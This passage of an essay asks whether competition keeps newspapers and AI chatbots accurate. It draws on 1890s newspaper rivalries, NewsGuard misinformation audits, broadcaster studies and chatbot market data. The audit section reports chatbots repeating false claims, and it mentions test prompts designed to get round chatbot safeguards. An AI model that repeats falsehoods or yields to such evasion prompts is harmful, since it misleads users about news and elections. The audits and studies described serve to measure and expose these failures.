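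A longer series makes competition look even less important. Hirano and Snyder (2024), in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, followed 414 papers for up to a century and compared how much space each gave to the two parties' politicians, institutions and events. Partisan coverage fell almost as much between 1920 and 1980 as it had between 1880 and 1920, although a growing number of American towns had only one newspaper in the later period. Hirano and Snyder did not test the effect of the number of rival papers, but they found that the spread of radio and television, which gave people other sources of news, had no detectable effect on how partisan local papers were. Professional standards may have mattered more, and so may the fact that a town's only paper can sell to both parties' supporters if it annoys neither.

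Newspapers can also converge without becoming neutral. When President Truman proposed national health insurance in 1949, opponents called it "socialized medicine". Hirano and Snyder found that Democratic and Republican papers used that phrase equally often, in about two-thirds of mentions of the plan.

### The Journal and the World

The best-known newspaper rivalry in American history took place in the middle of this supposed improvement. William Randolph Hearst bought the New York Journal in 1895 and set out to take readers from Joseph Pulitzer's New York World. Both papers' circulations passed a million, and according to EBSCO's *Hearst-Pulitzer Circulation War*, they did this by printing sensational stories, which newspapers across the country then imitated. *In a battle for readers, two media barons sparked a war* (Hamilton, 2019) reports that both owners put a good story ahead of the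 facts.

The main subject for the New York Journal and its rival, the World, was Cuba, where rebels were fighting Spanish rule. On 15 February 1898 an explosion sank the American battleship Maine in Havana harbour and killed more than 260 sailors. Two days later, when nobody knew the cause, the Journal told its readers that an enemy had done it. The World's reports were also exaggerated at times, according to the journalism historian W. Joseph Campbell. The navy later thought the most likely cause was a fire in a coal bunker, though experts still disagree.

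Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model predicts inaccurate reporting in this situation, because many readers already suspected Spain, hardly any could check the reports, and proof was not going to arrive in time to embarrass anyone. A second newspaper didn't help, because it wanted the same readers, who had the same suspicions. It could have gained by being more careful only if enough readers had wanted careful reporting. *How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model of rival news sources in which competition can push some of them to spread falsehoods even though this damages their reputations.

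The rivalry also led the papers to spend heavily on real reporting. The Journal had more than two dozen correspondents covering Cuba and the World had six, according to *American Correspondents Cover the Spanish-American War*, and sending a single story to New York could cost thousands of dollars. Campbell considers Hearst's willingness to spend on distant news an overlooked part of his journalism. But the same correspondents exaggerated their stories to match the headlines at home, and some created the events they reported. The Journal's men bribed prison officials in Havana, broke a young Cuban woman out of jail and brought her to New York, where the paper reported on her first elevator ride.

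All this brought in readers but little profit. The Journal put its war expenses at more than $750,000, and Campbell notes that during the war readership surged while advertising income fell and newsprint became more expensive. Klein and Leffler argue that future profits keep a seller honest, but that incentive is weak when a newspaper has few profits to protect and strong reason to chase the next day's sales.

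Both papers sold their reports to other newspapers, and so, according to *Public Opinion and the Spanish-American War* (1932), partisan accounts of the rebellion spread beyond New York to every part of the country. The measures of partisanship would have missed most of this, because a false report about a Spanish mine need not contain the word "slander" or favour either American party.

The most famous story about the rivalry is probably false. Hearst supposedly cabled an artist who was bored in Havana, "You furnish the pictures, and I'll furnish the war." The only original source is a memoir by James Creelman, a reporter who had worked for both papers. Journalists and scholars repeated the story for most of a century, and competition between them did very little to stop it.

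### What another newspaper adds

Having more newspapers might still help if they disagree. In *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) studied American newspapers of the 1920s. They found that households preferred papers that shared their politics, and that newspapers chose their politics partly to avoid competing directly with a rival.

Suppose a town has 60 Republican readers and 40 Democratic ones, who each buy one paper and choose it by its politics. The first paper will be Republican. A second Republican paper could hope for half of the 60, or 30 readers, whereas a Democratic paper would get all 40, so the second paper will be Democratic. If the split were 80 to 20, the second paper would do better as a Republican one, with 40 readers instead of 20. Competition therefore produces variety where the minority is large enough to be worth serving. The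 three economists' model, fitted to data on circulation, costs and income, also implies that competition increases variety, but that the market still supplies less of it than would be best for readers and advertisers together.

How a variety of newspapers affects accuracy depends on whether people read both sides. In 1870, 53% of the large American cities that had a daily paper had competing Republican and Democratic papers but no independent one. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin nevertheless judged that reporting of a scandal in these cities was probably biased and uninformative. They thought reporting improved when an independent paper joined or replaced the two partisan ones.

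Each new paper also takes readers from the old ones, and with them the money for reporters. In *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation*, Julia Cagé (2020) compared French counties where a local newspaper opened between 1944 and 2014 with similar counties where none did. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Afterwards, the counties with a new paper had fewer journalists in total, even counting those at the new paper. Their newspapers carried fewer articles and less hard news, and fewer people voted in local elections.

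Adding a newspaper can reduce the number of journalists because a reporter costs the same however many people read the story. One paper with 100,000 readers can spread a salary over all of them, while two papers with 50,000 each must both pay someone to cover the same council meeting, or send nobody. Cagé found the damage was greater where the population was more alike, which makes sense because the papers there were competing for the same readers instead of finding new ones.

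Cagé measured how much news the papers produced, not how accurate it was. A smaller newsroom might check its stories just as carefully. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that a rival will catch the first paper's mistakes, since that also takes reporters.

### Competition and fact-checking in the laboratory

Unlike history, an experiment can change one thing at a time. In *Reducing misinformation on social media* (Rentschler and Samad, 2026), 201 students at Utah State University played a game about news. A computer drew a red or a blue ball, and a "sender", representing a news company, chose how accurate a message about its colour would be. Accuracy ranged from 50%, which was free and no better than a coin toss, to 100%, which cost $10; 75% cost $2.50. A "receiver" saw the message and its accuracy rating, then decided whether to endorse it, which represented sharing a story online.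 The receiver earned $10 for endorsing a true message and lost $10 for endorsing a false one. The sender earned $10 for any endorsement, even of a false message.

A sender with no rival only needs to be accurate enough to win endorsement. Receivers endorsed 44% of messages rated about 60% accurate and 90% of those rated about 70%, so a lone sender had little reason to pay for accuracy much above 70%. With two senders, the receiver could endorse only one message, and both senders had to pay for their accuracy whether they won or lost. This made it worth being slightly more accurate than the other sender, however accurate the other was.

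In some sessions the experimenters added a fact-checker, which deleted a false message a quarter of the time and made the sender pay for a new one. Each student played only one version, for 20 rounds with changing partners.

| | Average accuracy that senders chose | Share of endorsed messages that were false |
|---|---|---|
| One sender | 74.3% | 24.8% |
| One sender and a fact-checker | 75.4% | 18.5% |
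| Two senders | 81.1% | 17.6% |
| Two senders and a fact-checker | 78.7% | 15.7% |

Competition made senders more careful. Fact-checking alone did not, but it reduced the number of falsehoods people passed on by almost as much because it removed some of them. People passed on the fewest falsehoods when both were used, but the difference from using either alone was small enough to be due to chance.

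In theory, combining competition with fact-checking could make senders less accurate. If receivers know that a checker has already removed some of the false messages, they can reasonably trust a less accurate sender, and senders can then spend less on accuracy. Average accuracy did fall from 81.1% to 78.7% when the fact-checker joined two competing senders. But Rentschler and Samad report two different significance levels for that comparison, and only one would normally count as evidence of a real effect, so the result doesn't confirm the theory.

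The result for competition is clear, but the experiment's conditions were very favourable. Every receiver saw exactly how reliable each message was before choosing. Newspaper readers don't have that information, and if they did, most of the difficulty in this subject would disappear. Of the four conditions, the experiment made noticing and tracing falsehoods effortless, and tested only whether the loss of customers is enough to make accuracy worth paying for. It also paid people to care about the truth, whereas the New York papers of 1898 could not count on their readers to care. On the other hand, the game left out reputation, because partners changed every round. Rentschler and Samad expect that competition would work even better if senders had reputations to protect, and that fact-checking might then make senders more careful as well.

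### How papers caught one another

Newspapers had no accuracy ratings, but they could read each other's reports. During the war of 1898, the Journal suspected the World of stealing its reports from Cuba. Copying was normal and both papers did it, but Arthur Brisbane, the Journal's editor, lost patience and printed a report that Colonel Reflipe W. Thenuz, an invented Austrian artillery officer in Spanish service, had died. The World soon reported the death too, as a special cable from its own despatch boat, according to *We Pilfer the News* (1898) in the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. The Journal then explained that "Reflipe W" is "We pilfer" backwards and "Thenuz" sounds like "the news".

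The Journal celebrated its victory for days. It announced that it would invite designs for a monument to the colonel and printed readers' letters calling Pulitzer's staff plagiarists, according to *American Correspondents Cover the Spanish-American War*. The joke reached New Zealand within months.

It worked because a newspaper's text is public, fixed and signed. Anyone could buy the World and see what it had printed about the colonel. Pulitzer could not take back the copies already sold, or blame the mistake on the wording of a reader's question, as a chatbot company could. The name at the top of the page showed whose mistake it was. The Journal also had a motive, since readers who lost respect for the World might switch.

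But the Journal was punishing theft, and it knowingly gave its own readers a false report to do so. Nothing suggests that this troubled anyone. The trap also shows that a second paper's report was weak evidence at the time. A New Yorker who read about Thenuz in both papers would reasonably have thought the story confirmed.

A century later the same features exposed a reporter who really was inventing things. In April 2003 the New York Times published an article by Jayson Blair about the family of a Texas soldier missing in Iraq. Macarena Hernandez of the San Antonio Express-News had written about the same family eight days earlier, and she recognised her own work in Blair's. Her editor complained to the Times, and Blair resigned within days. The Times then investigated his work and, in *Times Reporter Who Resigned Leaves Long Trail of Deception* (2003), reported problems in at least 36 of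 the 73 articles he had written since he began covering national news in October 2002, including invented scenes and reports from places he had not visited.

Hernandez had caught one copied article. Blair's editors found his inventions because his other articles were still on record under his name, so they could check them. When articles are signed and stay unchanged, exposing one error can help editors find many more.

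The San Antonio paper competed with the Times in what Gentzkow and Shapiro call the information market, because it had sent someone to cover the same family, though the two papers hardly competed for readers. Without that overlap, Blair might have gone uncaught for longer. He had earlier written that tobacco fields and cattle pastures were visible from the porch of Jessica Lynch, a soldier made famous by her rescue in Iraq. Her family noticed straight away that there were none, but they found it funny and did not call the Times.

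### The errors that rivals left alone

The Lynch family's reaction seems typical. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier sent local news and feature stories from fourteen American newspapers to people whom reporters had quoted or consulted for them, and asked what was wrong. The 4,800 people who replied found at least one error in 61% of the stories. This figure includes matters of judgement, such as missing information or the wrong emphasis, on which the reporter might disagree. It is still one of the highest rates in some seventy years of such surveys.

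*Setting the Record Straight* (Maier, 2007) reports that fewer than 2% of the articles with factual errors in ten daily newspapers led to a published correction. The rate is low partly because sources did not report errors to the papers. But someone had noticed these errors, and most went uncorrected even though the publisher's name was on the text.

Rivals had little reason to point out each other's errors. A newspaper that announced that its competitor had got a shopkeeper's age wrong would look petty and gain no readers. Maier's first survey found that people who had spotted more errors, or worse ones, thought the newspaper less credible. This loss of credibility is a penalty for errors, but a very weak one, because only a handful of people know enough about any one story to spot them.

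Rivals are also poor at catching an error they have printed themselves. In the 1930s a drifter sold one dubious article about a farming valley in Alaska to at least a dozen newspapers, according to Time's *Pledge Brown*. A paper in Topeka ran it in November and one in nearby Kansas City in December. Alaska's delegate to Congress exposed the drifter the following May, with an account of his career that filled more than four pages of the Congressional Record.

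Competition was good at punishing theft, wholesale fabrication and the suppression of a scandal that another paper was free to print. In each case a rival had its own evidence and something to gain by using it. Competition did much less to curb exaggerations that readers liked, stories that every paper had taken from the same source, and ordinary mistakes. Its failure with ordinary mistakes is the most surprising, because they easily meet three of the four conditions. A woman whose name is misspelt notices at once, knows which paper did it, and could be satisfied with a one-line correction. But she will probably renew her subscription anyway, and most other readers will never know about the mistake.

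## Have chatbots become more accurate as competition grew?

Zhang counted more than ten rivals to ChatGPT in early 2024, and chatbot companies have kept releasing new models since. If this competition disciplines the companies, their chatbots' answers should contain fewer falsehoods now than in early 2024. The evidence is mixed. In one regular series of tests, the share of false answers has moved between 18% and 40% with no clear trend, while a study of everyday news questions found some improvement.

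### Ten claims, three prompts

The series comes from NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites and keeps a catalogue of false claims circulating online. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims about politics, health, international affairs or companies for each round, and put each one to every chatbot in three ways. With a neutral prompt, they ask about the claim without taking a side. With a leading prompt, they ask for details as if the claim were true. With a malign prompt, they try to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions meant to get round its safeguards.

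This gives 30 answers for each chatbot. The analysts count an answer as a debunk if it correctly refutes the claim, and as a non-response if the chatbot declines to answer or says it doesn't know enough. If the chatbot repeats the claim, even with a warning to be careful, they count the answer as misinformation. The *false-claim rate* is the share of answers counted as misinformation.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the false information rate for the ten leading chatbots rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of over 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same eleven again in May 2026, but its public page for that round doesn't give an overall rate.

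The "doubling" depends on which months one compares. The rate of falsehoods was 30% in the first round, in July 2024, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. By July 2025 it had fallen by a third, to 20%, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The highest rate in the table below comes from NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025).

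| Round | False claim | Non-response | Debunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate moves so much partly because each round has only ten claims, and a single difficult one can affect many answers. In June 2025, for example, people online said flight-tracking data showed that a Chinese military cargo plane had flown to Iran during Iran's war with Israel. The data did not show this, but the Telegraph and an Australian news site had carried the story. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, report that six of eleven chatbots repeated the claim as fact in answer to one of three prompts. If those six did the same for the other two prompts, the claim produced 18 of that month's 94 false answers.

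NewsGuard's results also depend on timing, because it tests claims in the month they are spreading, when there may be little accurate reporting for a chatbot to find. It expects answers to improve as corrections appear, although Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, still got misinformation from several models after publishing its own articles. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reused NewsGuard's prompts and reached the conclusion in their title, *LLM-powered chatbot references to Kremlin disinformation reflect information gaps, not manipulation*. If they are right, the measured rate of false claims will be higher in a month with a new war even if no chatbot has changed.

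NewsGuard has also changed the test and the group of chatbots it covers. Every claim in its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) came from a single Russian propaganda network. By January 2026, the group included China's DeepSeek. On its first test, DeepSeek had failed to debunk 83% of claims, mostly because its answers were vague or unhelpful, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek’s chatbot achieves 17% accuracy, trails Western rivals in NewsGuard audit*.

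### More falsehoods and more debunks

The clearest change in the table is the fall in non-responses, from 31% to zero in a year. In 2024 most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Their developers then gave them web search and let them answer these questions.

The effect is easier to see in numbers of answers. Ten chatbots with 30 prompts each produce 300:

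- in August 2024, about 54 answers repeated a falsehood, 93 were non-responses and 153 were debunks;
- in August 2025, 105 repeated a falsehood, none was a non-response and 195 were debunks.

The chatbots gave 93 fewer non-responses than before, and instead repeated 51 more false claims and debunked 42 more. That almost doubled the number of false claims they repeated and raised the number they debunked by over a quarter. NewsGuard (2025) put the doubling in the headline of its press release. Further down, it reported that a broader failure rate, which counts non-responses as failures, had fallen from 49% to 35%.

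The share of chatbots' answers that were false rose from 26% to 35%. The chatbots may not have become worse at the questions they already answered, because the ones they used to refuse were probably harder. If their accuracy on the rest had stayed the same, 51 of the 93 new answers, or 55%, would have been false.

Whether the 2024 or 2025 chatbots were better depends on how much harm a falsehood does. Suppose a debunk earns one point and a non-response earns none, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. With no penalty for falsehoods, the 2025 chatbots score 195 points and the 2024 chatbots score 153. With a penalty of one point per falsehood, the 2024 chatbots score 99 and the 2025 chatbots score 90. The scores are equal when the penalty is about 0.8 of a point.

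Competition may well have favoured the change. Users know when a chatbot refuses to answer and can immediately ask another, but a convincing falsehood gives them no reason to switch. NewsGuard observed that developers were less willing to settle for "an incomplete product" that avoided questions about the news. If customers drove this, they got fewer refusals but more falsehoods that they couldn't detect.

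NewsGuard blames web search for the extra falsehoods because it exposes chatbots to unreliable sites, some set up to mislead AI systems. This explanation doesn't fit every product. Perplexity, which has searched the web since its launch, debunked all the claims in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them a year later. Claude gained web search in March 2025 and had a false-claim rate of 10% before and after.

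### Objections to the test

NewsGuard's false-claim rate does not estimate how often a typical user receives a falsehood, because it gives each kind of prompt equal weight, and surely far fewer than a third of ordinary questions come from propagandists. Some critics also say that the leading and malign prompts set out to provoke falsehoods. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard replies that real people ask such questions, some to support what they already believe and others to produce propaganda. It is also useful to know how a chatbot copes with a badly framed question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a separate test on emerging news, in which six chatbots performed much worse when the prompts were imperfect.

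NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI companies custom tests and access to its catalogue of false claims, and says that developers use its data to fine-tune their models. Alarming results could help sell these services. A company that bought the catalogue might also do better on NewsGuard's tests without becoming more accurate about anything else. Axios reported that none of the ten companies replied when NewsGuard asked them to comment on the August 2025 results.

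### Everyday questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested chatbots with questions that audiences had really asked, rather than with propaganda. The BBC and the Union, an association of public broadcasters, chose 30 questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot, in 14 languages, and asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing and context, and on whether the chatbot had mixed opinion with fact or added opinions of its own.

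Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems, which include giving no source, were the most common, at 31%, while 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy. Some of the mistakes were basic. In late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April and Copilot's answer included the date of his death.

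The BBC compared its results with those of a similar study it ran in December 2024. Significant issues fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a drop too large to put down to chance. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. On accuracy, Gemini improved most, from 46% to 25%, and Copilot also improved, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not.

The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which should have made an improvement harder to find. ChatGPT ran on the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds, which may be why its accuracy stayed the same.

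One would hope that competition pushes a weak product to catch up with its rivals. In the full study, all four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. But Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of answers, three times as many as ChatGPT, so whatever narrowed the gap in accuracy had not done the same for sourcing.

The chatbots also refused only 0.5% of the broadcasters' questions, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. This supports NewsGuard's finding that refusals had almost vanished, although chatbots had never refused many ordinary news questions.

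The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they compete with chatbots for people who want news. They complain in their report that AI answers are drawing readers away from publishers. This is an example of Zhang's external competition, since the broadcasters have paid to find errors that they gain from exposing. That stake may also have led the journalists to mark the answers strictly.

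### Chatbots against search engines

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines. They wrote a neutral and a leading question, but no malign prompts, about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. All six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Meta AI and Grok) rejected the premise. Across the 30 questions, they debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time on average.

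NPR counted only the worst failures when it compared the chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if nothing in its answer challenged the story, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated it. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

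This standard was lenient to both search engines and chatbots. A search engine could pass with one good link, even if the reader never opened it, and a chatbot could pass with a caveat late in its answer. Meta AI, for instance, treated an invented report in the French magazine Le Point as genuine, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

The result is good news for people who have moved from search engines to chatbots, but it does not show that chatbots have improved. NewsGuard had already recorded debunks in 75% of chatbot answers in July 2025, counting answers to malign prompts.

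The summaries' poor accuracy is more suggestive. People choose which chatbot to use, but summaries appear automatically with search results, and Google's users cannot turn them off. If customers mainly discipline the products they choose, we would expect the summaries to be less accurate. But the search companies may also use cheaper models for the summaries, which would also make them less accurate.

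Google criticized the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links and that people rarely ask such questions. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said it encourages users to check sources. The failed searches that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary.

Elections seem to be harder for chatbots. Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. As in the broadcasters' study, the larger figure combines factual errors with judgements about quality, and only the smaller one measures accuracy.

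Chatbots made fewer errors on practical questions about voting. The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products for a non-profit organisation. It found that 13.9% of their answers in October 2026 were wrong or out of date, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline.

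### Did the less accurate chatbots lose users?

Chatbots differ enough in accuracy that the choice between them matters. In September 2025 NewsGuard published scores for each product for the first time, using the August results. The Decoder reported that Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT and Meta AI in 40%, Perplexity in 47% and Inflection's Pi in 57%. Each score is based on only 30 answers, so chance can easily move one near the middle by 17 points in either direction. Claude was clearly better than Pi, but the 7-point gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity could be due to chance.

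The ranking is also unstable. By January 2026, Gemini's rate was about 40% and ChatGPT's was over 30%, while Claude had not repeated any false claims, according to Question Everything's *Claude's Russian Disinformation Problem*. But on voting questions that October, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of those findings. A customer who had left ChatGPT for Claude because of NewsGuard's scores could have got worse advice about how to vote.

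The testers checked the chatbots' answers and did not track users, so their results cannot show whether any company lost users because of inaccuracy. During the first year, NewsGuard published only averages, partly to encourage the companies to cooperate. In June 2025 it offered the results for each product to people who worked at AI companies, but not to the public. Readers could learn that chatbots repeated falsehoods but not which ones did so most often, so the second condition for market discipline, that people can trace an error to its producer, was not met.

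A poor score may do little to make a chatbot more accurate. Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, had a false-claim rate of 37% in both August 2024 and August 2025. In April 2026 it repeated half of a set of false claims about the Iran war when NewsGuard asked in English, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*. France's armed forces ministry is a Mistral customer, but the ministry told NewsGuard that it uses a completely different, customised tool.

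Claude is the closest example of the market rewarding accuracy. It had the lowest false-claim rate in all seven NewsGuard audits published from March 2025, and by spring 2026 its user numbers were rising sharply. But people also choose Claude for other reasons, such as writing code, and no evidence links its growth to its accuracy on news.

Claude's accuracy then seemed to slip. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) found that in late April Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to neutral and leading prompts, and pro-Iranian ones in 4 of 20. Some people in the industry guessed that the new users had strained Anthropic's computers, and that the company had responded by making Claude put less effort into each answer. If they were right, Claude became less accurate because it had attracted more customers.

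That is speculation. Claude had given false information in 3 of 45 answers in a test of Russian claims a year earlier, and with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. Anthropic said in April that it had fixed faults in its coding and productivity tools, but it did not mention the consumer chatbot. The company asked NewsGuard about the test's method but had not answered questions about the findings when NewsGuard published them.

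### Why nobody can isolate the effect of competition

When ChatGPT had few rivals, NewsGuard tempted it with 100 false narratives, and it produced false or misleading claims 80% of the time. A later test of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, found rates between 80% and 98%. Supporters of competition could cite the fall to 28% in January 2026, but the figures are not directly comparable because the early test set out to tempt the chatbot into producing misinformation, as only a third of the January 2026 prompts did.

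Even if chatbots had clearly become more accurate, it would be uncertain whether competition was the cause. Researchers can't compare markets the way Cagé compared French counties, because the same few companies sell much the same products across most of the world. They also can't observe what ChatGPT would have been like in 2025 if Gemini and Claude had not existed.

Too many other things changed between August 2024 and August 2025 to isolate the effect of competition. The companies replaced their models, added web search and stopped the chatbots from refusing to answer. Propagandists were also active, and Marchl and colleagues report that one pro-Kremlin network of nearly 300 sites published 6.3 million articles in 2025, repeating 115 false claims. Chatbots could have become better at judging sources and still have repeated more falsehoods because they were exposed to more of them.

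NewsGuard has good reason to use new claims in each round, since a developer could correct the old ones by hand. But nobody can then tell from the results whether a chatbot got worse or the claims got harder. To find out, a tester would have to put the same claims to an old and a new version of the chatbot on the same day. That would show whether the chatbot had improved, but not why. The company might have feared losing customers, its researchers might have found a better method, or it might have bought a list of false claims from NewsGuard.

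## Can people compare chatbots and leave the inaccurate ones?

The accuracy tests did not track what users do after a wrong answer, but surveys, traffic counts and experiments give some idea. This evidence concerns two of the four conditions for market discipline: that somebody notices an error, and that the producer loses customers because of it. Many people now have easy access to several chatbots, but they often use them for different tasks, and they are bad at recognising a wrong answer that reads well.

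### How use is divided

ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot and Gemini the second on every measure in the table below, although the measures count different things. The website figures are Similarweb's estimates of visits to seven chatbots' sites, published in the marketing firm Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). These estimates exclude phone apps, Meta AI inside Meta's apps, and Microsoft's Copilot inside Windows. The user figures are from Sensor Tower, as reported in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, and the app figures are from Apptopia, as reported in Fortune (2026).

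The last two rows come from surveys. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American AI users which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of all American adults who ever use each chatbot, so one person can appear in several columns.

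| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to seven chatbot websites, worldwide, October 2026 | 57% | 25% | 12% |
| Users worldwide, end of May 2026 | 46% | 28% | 10% |
| Mobile apps, early 2026 | 45% | 25% | not given |
| Main assistant of American AI users, June 2026 | 58% | 25% | 7% |
| American adults who ever use it, February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% |

The choice of measure matters more for the smaller chatbots. Grok had 15% of the app market in early 2026 but less than 4% of website visits. Some published "market shares" do not measure use. Statcounter's figure for ChatGPT fell from 80% in September 2026 to 52% in October, while ChatGPT's share of website visits changed by less than a percentage point. Momentic thinks Statcounter counts the visitors that chatbots send to other websites.

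The chatbot market has become less concentrated, whichever measure is used. The Herfindahl index for visits to the seven websites fell from about 6,040 in February 2025 to about 3,970 in October 2026. The index for newspapers in the average American city was 5,833 in 1920, so by this rough comparison chatbot users have more choice than newspaper readers had.

ChatGPT's share fell mostly because Gemini and Claude grew, not because people abandoned it. Its website had 6.05 billion visits in October 2026, only 2% fewer than a year earlier, while its share dropped from 73% to 57%. The more accurate chatbots did not obviously grow faster. Perplexity, which had one of the worst NewsGuard scores in August 2025, lost 60% of its website visits in the year to October 2026, though many of its users are on its app. But Gemini's visits more than doubled over the same year, just after the European broadcasters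 had found its sourcing much worse than its rivals'.

### The chatbot that is already there

Many people see AI answers in search engines without choosing a chatbot. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a survey in nine countries, in which 57% of people had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine during the previous week.

Something similar is happening on phones, where Google is replacing Google Assistant, Android's voice assistant, with Gemini. According to PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With*, people used the old assistant largely because it was already on their phones, and Gemini is likely to gain users by replacing it, without anyone having to change a habit.

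Microsoft puts Copilot into Windows, its Edge browser and its office software. The American audience of Copilot's website roughly doubled in the spring of 2026, but about two-thirds of visits ended after a single page. Momentic suspects Microsoft was sending people there from another product. Many Copilot users also have no subscription to cancel. Zou found that only 28% of Copilot's paying users bought the plan themselves, compared with 79% of ChatGPT's. An employee who catches Copilot in an error can complain to the IT department, but the employer decides whether to leave.

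Making a chatbot the default, though, gets people to try it more reliably than it gets them to depend on it. A fifth of Zou's respondents had used Meta AI in the past month, but fewer than one in a hundred relied on it as their main assistant. Gemini reached 77% of respondents and ChatGPT 86%, but ChatGPT was the main assistant of more than twice as many. Defaults still make market discipline difficult, because a company with a default position keeps an audience for its answers even if most of that audience prefers another product for serious questions.

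### What a user would leave behind

Zhang expected switching to be easy because people don't need to use the same chatbot as each other. They still don't, but a chatbot can now become more useful the longer a person uses it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have a feature called *memory*, which stores details from past conversations and uses them in later answers. A user who moves to a rival has to provide those details again. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several AI models, stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already had details about his love of birds, which Claude lacked.

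Users may not know what they would lose by switching chatbots. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined ChatGPT's memory and found that the system, far more than the user, determined what was stored. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that years of stored conversations will make leaving harder and concentrate the market, and that a right to transfer one's stored memory to a competitor would reduce both effects.

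It is uncertain whether companies would make AI memory portable without a law requiring it. *Beyond Provenance* (2026) models a single company that controls people's AI memory and shows that it won't do so voluntarily. Competing companies might offer portability to attract customers, but every established company also has a reason to hold back, because it gains when its own users find it hard to leave. The paper leaves open which incentive would be stronger.

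Habit can keep people using a chatbot even when they would lose little by switching. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025 for *Beyond Benchmarks* and concluded that switching costs were negligible. Yet people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. Habit may explain the gap, or people who liked ChatGPT less may have tried something else first. In Zou's survey, people who mainly used Gemini gave switching costs the lowest rating as a reason for their choice and were also the least likely to divide their tasks between assistants.

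A small inconvenience can keep a user from switching chatbots, because it only has to outweigh the errors the user notices. Suppose someone asks 100 questions a month, and a rival would get five more of them right. If the user notices one wrong answer in five, the rival seems better by only one answer a month. The user may not think that is worth an afternoon spent teaching a new chatbot about their job, family and hobbies.

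### Several chatbots, different tasks

Multi-homing, or using more than one chatbot, could make up for this, since people who already do it can shift their questions without closing an account. Estimates of the share who multi-home range from a fifth to more than four-fifths, mainly because researchers have asked different groups of people about different behaviour.

- Awan and colleagues found that 82% of 170 active users had used two or more chatbots in the past six months, and 53% had used three or more. They recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and about 80% of their respondents used AI daily.
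- Zou, whose sample was weighted to resemble American AI users, found that four in five had tried a second assistant. About 43% used different main assistants for different kinds of task.
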